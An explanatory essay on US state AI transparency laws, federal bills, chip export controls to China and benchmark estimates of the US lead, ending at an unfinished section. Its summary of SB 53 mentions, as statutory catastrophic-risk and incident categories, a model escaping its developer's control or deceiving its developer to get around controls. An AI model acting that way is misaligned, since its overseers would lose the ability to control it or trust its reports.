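# AI transparency requirements and US competitiveness with China

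## Transparency rules and chip export controls as they stand

AI transparency requirements legally oblige developers to publish or report information about their AI models, the tests they ran on them, or safety incidents involving them. Developers do not need permission to build or release a model under these requirements. In the United States, the requirements come from state laws. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Chip export controls are federal rules that apply to sellers rather than AI developers. They restrict the sale to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips.

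Opponents of transparency laws argue that reporting requirements would slow American developers enough for Chinese developers to catch up. Supporters reply that the requirements are light and that access to chips matters far more to competition with China. Others respond that the chip controls have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of fewer chips.

Both sets of rules are based on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours. All three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of that rate would take nearly four months to reach the threshold.

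Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises when training methods improve, and a method that doubles it produces an equally capable model with half the operations. Rising efficiency weakens both sets of rules, because a developer can train a strong model below the statutory compute threshold and can also use fewer or weaker chips. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases its main models as open weights.

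### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recalls that critics attacked that bill for creating new liability for harms, requiring developers to build in a shutdown capability, and making cloud computing companies verify their customers' identities. SB 53 dropped that approach in favor of disclosure.

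AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

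A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what the company does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet, but it requires the company to follow its own framework, and a company that doesn't can be fined. The company may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

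"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

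Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a model's release, so the law imposes no waiting period. For a company below the revenue threshold, the report is little more than a fact sheet with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may meet the requirement with a system card or model card (the technical document they commonly publish with a new model). The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

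Developers must report incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The narrow definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control, or theft of a model's weights, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. A foreign government's theft of a model's weights would therefore not be reportable on its own unless it resulted in death or injury.

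A large frontier developer also sends the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

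SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Some summaries give $10 million, which comes from an earlier version of the bill. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the cut "from $10 million to $1 million" among the amendments. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a company with a model above the compute threshold but revenue below $500 million has reporting duties but does not face the fine.

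These definitions do not depend on a developer's nationality. In practice, the compute threshold excluded Chinese models, at least when the law passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, and that gains in efficiency could let other capable and risky models do the same. The statute addresses this through an annual review, first due by January 1, 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends whether to change the thresholds but cannot change them itself.

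### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's SB 53 but is now a near copy of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and impose nearly identical safety-framework duties.

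The differences are administrative. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learn enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. It also creates an office with rulemaking power inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must file a statement with that office naming their owners and contact persons, and must share the office's running costs. They may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement identifies the company and includes nothing about whether a model is safe.

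Illinois went further. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, which made Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. (Their comparison gives New York a $100 million compute-cost test and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk. The amended New York text contains no such cost test, and its threshold is 50 people.)

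Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties concerning its framework, release reports and statements about risk, and assesses the internal controls behind them. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may require the review to take place on its premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An unfavorable report can embarrass the company and give the attorney general a lead, but the Act does not require the company to wait for the report before releasing a model.

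| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Company filing and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
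| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company that sells nationwide will have to meet all three laws, so in practice it will have to meet the shortest deadline. To avoid some duplication, each law lets a state agency recognize a federal standard as equivalent, and developers can then comply with that standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that this option covers only incident reporting in California and New York, while Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits.

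### A scale of duties

"AI regulation" covers duties of very different weight, and much of the dispute over competitiveness turns on which of them a speaker has in mind. From lightest to heaviest, they are:

1. **Publishing.** The developer puts its safety framework and release reports on its own website.
2. **Incident reports.** The developer tells a government agency, by a deadline, that something has gone badly wrong.
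3. **Confidential reports to government.** The developer sends officials material that the public does not see, such as the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.
4. **Outside audits.** An independent party examines the developer's records and reports on what it finds.
5. **Pre-release approval.** A government body must clear a model before the developer may release it.

The strictest requirement in California and New York is confidential reporting, while in Illinois it is audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

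Rules that require developers to publish information, report incidents or file confidential reports are clearly transparency requirements. An audit requirement also counts if the auditor's verdict cannot delay a release. The Illinois audit meets this condition, though it costs more than a report and lets outsiders see a company's secrets. Pre-release approval is different because the release date depends on how fast a government body works. Under a reporting rule, the developer still chooses the date, and the burden is mainly staff time and fees. We therefore cannot infer much about reporting rules from evidence that approval rules delay products, or defend approval rules with evidence that reporting costs little.

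### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, but its members drafted bills throughout the year, and their proposals became more demanding. Most also involve preemption, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same matter.

The first was a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. It would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covers workforce training and cybersecurity, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies its rules for frontier models as the most important part for many developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section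 Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms. The first term puts the draft at about the level of outside audits. The second suggests that somebody would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which no state law provides for.

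On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its provisions as model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports, continuing assessments and independent audits, with duties that increase with the developer's size. This is close to a national version of the Illinois law. The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "AI-related development expenditures", so spending on AI may count toward a developer's size, whereas the state laws use only revenue. A spending test would cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much.

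The Senate talks that became public in September go beyond transparency. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. No text was public at that point, and the negotiators had not settled the extent of the blocking power or who would run the safety tests. A power to block is somewhat weaker than pre-release approval, because a release goes ahead unless the government steps in, but it still gives officials some control over the release date.

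### Chip export controls since 2022

The chip export controls are older than the transparency rules and have been less stable. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes them and requires a license to export chips that exceed set technical limits. Policy can change through either the limits or how readily the bureau grants licenses.

The first broad controls came on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips, which was capped at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The same rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then made versions for the Chinese market, including the H800, which kept most of the H100's processing speed but cut the exchange rate from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The lower rate hampers training, in which thousands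 of chips must constantly share results, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau closed this gap by replacing the data-transfer-rate test with limits on total processing performance and on performance per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, with roughly 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but slightly faster access to memory. The H20 was poor for training but fairly good for running finished models, where memory is often the bottleneck. In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in AI chips.

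Export policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with quotas for most countries. The Trump administration announced its repeal in May, days before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

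In a larger loosening, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, which is between six and seven times that of the H20. In January 2026, the Bureau implemented the change with a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of about that class. The rule's conditions included testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained above the performance limit for case-by-case review.

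Several members of Congress wanted tighter terms. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but it was left out of the final bill. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, to curb smuggling. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to Chinese customers who rent restricted chips over the internet. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with arms sales. Any of these bills, and the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

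## The arguments on each side

The competitiveness argument is that transparency requirements would slow American developers enough for China to catch up or pull ahead. It starts from the fact that California can fine a company in San Francisco but has little power over one in Hangzhou. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House for OpenAI, listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, partly because they are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies".

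In its strongest form, the argument against transparency requirements is that the American lead is only a matter of months, so even a small delay takes up a noticeable share of it. State laws burden only the American side, and they do so again with every new model. They also provide limited safety, because a dangerous model released in China would threaten Americans whatever California requires. On this view, the United States should hesitate to accept even a modest handicap.

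### How a rule could slow developers

Opponents worry about at least six different handicaps, and reporting rules are much more likely to cause some than others. The most obvious is the staff time and money needed to comply. Somebody has to write the safety framework, summarize the tests and file the reports, and the people who know enough to do it are often researchers the lab needs for other work. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that such work burdens small companies most because they lack the staff to do it. This is a strong objection to many state AI bills but a weak one to the frontier laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue.

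California's law imposes no waiting period, but it could delay a release indirectly. Lawyers will want to check a safety report that can now bring a fine, and a company that has publicly promised certain tests has to finish them. Supporters of the law would count the delay for testing as a benefit.

Rivals might also learn something from what companies disclose. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) opposed mandated disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. The state laws require companies to describe risks and precautions, but not training methods, and they allow redaction. Some information could still leak, because test results show roughly how capable a model is, Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents, and confidential filings give hackers another target.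 But a Chinese developer that wants to match an American model can learn far more by distillation (training on the stronger model's outputs) or by hiring people who have built such a model.

Companies complain most often about conflicting state rules. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states by March 2025, and Thierer counted more than 1,000 by that September. Most of those bills did not concern frontier models, and most bills never become law. State rules can also differ without conflicting. A company that meets the shortest reporting deadline also meets the longer ones, so it faces one strict standard rather than several incompatible ones. Thierer objects to that outcome too, arguing that it lets one or two large states set policy for the whole country. This is a serious argument about federalism, but it does not show that the resulting standard is slow or expensive to meet.

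Mild rules may grow into strict ones. Recent history gives this worry some support. California required disclosure in September 2025, Illinois added audits nine months later, and by September 2026 senators were negotiating a power to block releases. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that a first measure can lead to the next by making it cheaper. Once companies file reports and an office reads them, adding an audit costs less. But not every change has been toward stricter rules. California's vetoed SB 1047 was stricter than the law that replaced it, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. Alarming new capabilities, rather than the earlier laws, could also explain the later proposals.

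Finally, capital and talent might leave. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects examples of this warning, including a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But British witnesses also described an exodus of companies to the United States, so the survey is weak evidence that companies would leave the United States. Moving also wouldn't help an American lab much, because a company that sells nationwide must meet all three state laws wherever its offices are.

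### Which rules the speakers mean

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", is the best-known proponent of the claim. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that he warned in June that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead of six to nine months. "Overregulation" is a broad term, but in July Sacks named specific measures, including data-center bans and pre-release approval. Neither of these is a transparency requirement. A ban on data centers directly reduces compute, and pre-release approval lets officials influence the release date.

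In January 2025, Sacks wrote on X that President Biden's 2023 executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies". The order's main binding rule for frontier developers required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training run and the results of safety tests. Sacks was therefore criticizing a transparency requirement, with the same threshold that the states later adopted, but he didn't name a model that the order had delayed.

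OpenAI's submission used broader language than its example supports. Lehane warned of "burdensome compliance requirements" and asked for relief from state rules on frontier model security, citing SB 1047 as an example. Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier, and it would have required much more than disclosure. Investors had also used the China argument against it. Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications in US’ tech race* objected to strict requirements that developers would have to meet before training and deploying large models.

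Google has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, saying that a fragmented system would slow development. By June 2026, the company said in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. It also proposed a national body, funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. Before each major release, developers would attest to this body that they had followed their own frameworks. Independent auditors would check them every year and report confidentially to the body. These duties are heavier than California's. Google still wanted a single national system, and its terms for audits, such as limits on which documents auditors see, protect know-how from disclosure. But it evidently did not think that reporting requirements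 in themselves would make the US fall behind China.

Thierer asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and proposed that federal bodies oversee their safety and security instead. He quoted New York Governor Hochul as evidence of concern about differing state rules. She had said a week earlier that such rules were no "model for inspiring innovation", and three months later she signed the RAISE Act, New York's own law on frontier models.

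President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, argued in general terms that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Its leading example was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but two provisions concerned disclosure. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The second instruction suggests that the administration did not think every reporting requirement would end the American lead.

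*California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (Omaar, 2025), published by the Center for Data Innovation, is the most direct criticism of an actual transparency law. Omaar grants that SB 53 has some merits in substance and that the same provisions in a federal law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress", but argues that a state law does harm by splitting the national market. So the most precise critics object to states writing the rules or to approval powers, and the broad warnings about China depend on those stronger measures for their force.

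### The case for disclosure

Adam Billen is vice president of public policy at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. He told TechCrunch in October 2025 that it was "genuinely intellectually dishonest" to say that such bills would stop the United States from beating China. He argued that companies already test their models and publish model cards, although some had begun to skimp, and that a law would hold them to these practices. He said people who cared about beating China would push for chip export controls. Encode had already answered this kind of objection in *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (Gandhi, 2024), which defended the much stricter SB 1047.

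Others agree that the burden is light. Encode stressed in its release that SB 53 reaches only a few well-funded companies, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already say they do. Some groups that are usually wary of regulation also support it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment.

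One reply is that if the law only repeats existing practice, it adds little safety either. Anthropic answered this objection when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without a legal duty, competition would tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. That is a good reason for a common rule, but it implies that disclosure burdens companies, since otherwise they would not be tempted to cut it back. A common rule removes the disadvantage of disclosing when American competitors don't, but leaves any disadvantage against Chinese companies. Anthropic judged that remaining disadvantage small. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, said the law "balances public safety with continued innovation", and a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step.

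Anthropic pairs this position with support for chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* reports that its witness, Chhabra, planned to urge Congress to extend the American compute advantage through strict controls. The two policies are compatible if compute determines who wins the race and reporting is a small burden.

Some supporters go further and say that rules speed up innovation. In a release from the California State Senate, the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, said that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. That claim needs separate evidence, and Abiri has made the longest attempt to provide it.

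### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that speed protects a country better than oversight does, so safety rules should wait until the race is won. He argues that this belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows development enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first brings a net strategic benefit.

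Abiri argues against the idea that a lead in AI can last, because knowledge spreads quickly. Developers release models openly, researchers change employers, and falling costs let latecomers repeat earlier achievements. He also points to the narrowing benchmark gap between US and Chinese models and to DeepSeek's low reported training cost. Much of this is right, and it weakens the case for racing to an unassailable lead first and regulating afterwards.

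The competitiveness claim can hold even if no lead lasts. Someone who thinks leads are always temporary may still want the United States to keep renewing its own, and may see a short lead as a reason to avoid delay because there is less to spare. Abiri concedes part of this when he writes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. He also cites the contrary view, from the Center for a New American Security, that leadership in AI compounds, in which case a few months could matter a great deal.

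The assumption that regulation slows developers down matters most for transparency requirements, and Abiri's best evidence on it concerns China. Sacks had written that China would "obviously not" burden its own developers. To show that China does regulate heavily, Abiri points out that it has imposed binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before public release, and that Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for clearance. The competitiveness claim depends on US developers facing a heavier burden than their Chinese rivals, so heavier rules in China weaken it. Yet Abiri later argues that regulation needn't slow developers down, on the grounds that most leading Chinese models cleared the same process within weeks.

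His other evidence on drag often compares the wrong things. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, cut authorization time by 40 percent compared with the regulator's ordinary approval process. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the system. Both cases suggest that a well-run approval process is faster than a badly run one, but neither compares regulation with no regulation or involves a reporting rule. IBM reported that data-provenance standards cut its data-clearance time by more than half, but this was a company's own program rather than a legal duty.

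Abiri also presents a survey as early data on "AI-specific regulation", although the investors in it were discussing the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He cites a game-theoretic study in which minimal regulation never maximizes consumer welfare, but consumer welfare and a national lead are different goals. He says OpenAI warned about "even modest compliance requirements", but Lehane wrote "burdensome" ones. Abiri admits that bad regulation causes real drag, citing American banking rules. His evidence supports the claim that the design of regulation matters. But his list of governance measures combines licensing and disclosure, as his opponents do, so it doesn't show how much of a burden disclosure alone would be.

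On net strategic benefit, Abiri argues that unregulated speed creates the dangers it is supposed to guard against, because capabilities leak to adversaries within months and the absence of safeguards makes propaganda, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable systems more likely. This is a reasonable objection to abandoning oversight, but Abiri overstates it when he says that deregulation will "guarantee" the deployment of systems that nobody can control. State legislators also faced a different choice. Even if total deregulation is dangerous, whether SB 53 improves security depends on whether published frameworks and incident reports change what companies do.

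### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, formalizes the worry about racing. In its model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a team that takes full precautions eliminates that risk but lowers its score by 1.

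A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It prefers to do so whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), its payoff from losing, where e is the enmity between the teams. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. A larger lead allows more caution, so people worried about safety may also want the lead to be large.

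Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the risk of disaster rises as competing teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. In one example, two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5. If neither team knows any capability, both choose full safety because they expect to gain too little from cutting corners. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the average risk of disaster is about 42 percent. The increase comes from close races, in which a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

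The information in the model concerns capability, whereas the state laws mainly require information about precautions, so this result may not count against transparency requirements. The release reports do reveal some capabilities through the results of dangerous-capability tests, but public benchmarks and the AI models themselves already reveal much more. The model also leaves out the main benefit that disclosure might bring, which is that a team could see a rival's safety level and respond with restraint.

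The same payoffs can make a serious case for the competitiveness claim. If the leader is again 0.3 ahead with enmity of 0.5, and a law forces the leader alone up to a safety level of 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5, which it prefers to losing. The one-sided mandate therefore raises everyone's risk of disaster from 40 percent to slightly over 50 percent. SB 53 contains no such mandate, because it lets each company set its own standard. The result also depends on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, so the model cannot serve as evidence that regulation slows companies down.

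### Scarcity as a spur to invention

The efficiency claim is that chip export controls push Chinese developers to invent methods that need less compute. It derives from the theory of induced innovation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, for example by building labor-saving machines when wages rise. When chips are scarce, AI researchers likewise have more reason to work on methods that train a good model with fewer operations or less data traffic between chips.

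Economists have since added two complications. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that companies want to reduce total cost and don't mind which input they save. American labs spend enormous sums on compute, so they also profit from a method that halves the compute they need. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes two opposing forces. Scarcity raises an input's price, which rewards research that makes the input more productive, but abundance creates a bigger market for technologies that use it. The first force is stronger when other inputs are poor substitutes. In AI, people disagree about how well clever researchers can substitute for chips.

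In AI research, unlike in Hicks's example, finding an efficient method itself takes compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who thinks compute is probably the decisive factor in the competition, points out that more of it lets a developer run more experiments. Controls may therefore make it harder for developers to discover how to save compute, even though they have more reason to try.

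The efficiency claim has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, that controls redirect Chinese research toward saving compute, is very plausible. The strong version is that the resulting savings make up for the missing chips, or more than make up for them. Suppose capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. If developers in both countries used the same share of it for training, Chinese methods would have to be about ten times as efficient as American ones to match American capability. A tenfold improvement over last year's methods would not be enough if American labs had improved as well, and they can adopt any technique that Chinese developers publish.

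Chinese executives have described the computing shortage as a serious handicap. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud division, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States "in the short term". That qualification is consistent with both sides' arguments, because controls could hurt Chinese companies now and still produce a stronger competitor later.

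### How the two claims affect each other

A small slowdown from transparency requirements would matter more if American developers had only a narrow lead over Chinese ones. That lead will be larger if chip export controls work, and smaller if they fail because Chinese developers make up for missing chips with greater efficiency.

Whether a transparency rule would eliminate the American lead over China depends on the size of the lead and how much the rule slows American developers. Suppose the lead is eight months, which is within Sacks's range, and developers in both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. A rule that slowed American developers by 1 percent would shorten the lead by about an eighth of a month each year, so the lead would last more than sixty years. To eliminate it in two years, the rule would have to slow them by a third. If the lead were only two months, a slowdown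 of about 8 percent would eliminate it in the same time.

A delay to releases would not accumulate the way a slowdown in research would. The strongest form of the claim is right that the burden would return with every model, but if each model came out two weeks late while work on the next one continued, the US lead in publicly released models would shrink by only two weeks in total. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too.

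Two replies from supporters of transparency conflict, though each may be sound on its own. Billen's assumes that export controls protect the US lead, while Abiri cites the controls as evidence that no lead can be protected. If Abiri is right that controls have spurred Chinese efficiency, "chips matter far more" becomes a weaker answer to the worry that transparency requirements slow US developers. Supporters can still answer that reporting costs very little, an argument that doesn't depend on whether the controls work.

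### Disclosure and chip sales

Trump's order against state AI laws invoked a race with adversaries, but he signed it three days after clearing Nvidia's H200 chips for sale to China. Critics see a contradiction. If the US lead is so fragile that reporting requirements endanger it, they ask, why sell China the chips it lacks? Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a policy think tank, argued against such sales in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), saying that providing cutting-edge chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race".

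The charge does not apply to every opponent of state rules. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and for China to be kept in the most restricted tier of export policy. Google took a position in between, accepting that export controls could serve national security but complaining that the Biden administration's rules burdened American cloud companies.

Those who favor sales reply that selling chips to China is a way to compete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". While those developers write software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and less money for research. A ban would give those companies a protected home market. This answers the charge of contradiction, because someone can believe both that regulation slows American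 developers and that chip bans speed up their Chinese rivals.

Selling the H200 to China helps Chinese developers immediately, since it is far faster than the H20 they could buy before. The United States benefits later, and only if those developers remain dependent on American chips. They can train on Nvidia's chips today while Huawei improves its own, and Chinese officials, who discouraged purchases of the H20, clearly see the danger of dependence. The threat to cut off supply is also hard to use more than once, because carrying it out gives every buyer a reason to find another supplier. Anyone who accepts that risk with advanced chips but considers a published safety framework too risky needs to explain why the framework would set the United States back by more months than the chips would move China forward.

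## Benchmark measurements of the US lead over China

Estimates made in 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from a few weeks to nine months. Much of that spread arises because the estimates used different tests, compared different pairs of American and Chinese models, and did not all include models that only the developer's staff could use.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because models soon score close to 100 percent on it. Evaluators also rarely run every model on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

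The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one unknown capability, C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty, D, and an unknown slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models that share no benchmark still get comparable values of C if other models' results link them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

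Epoch AI measured the pace of progress by fitting a straight line through the scores of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The period begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

### From points to months

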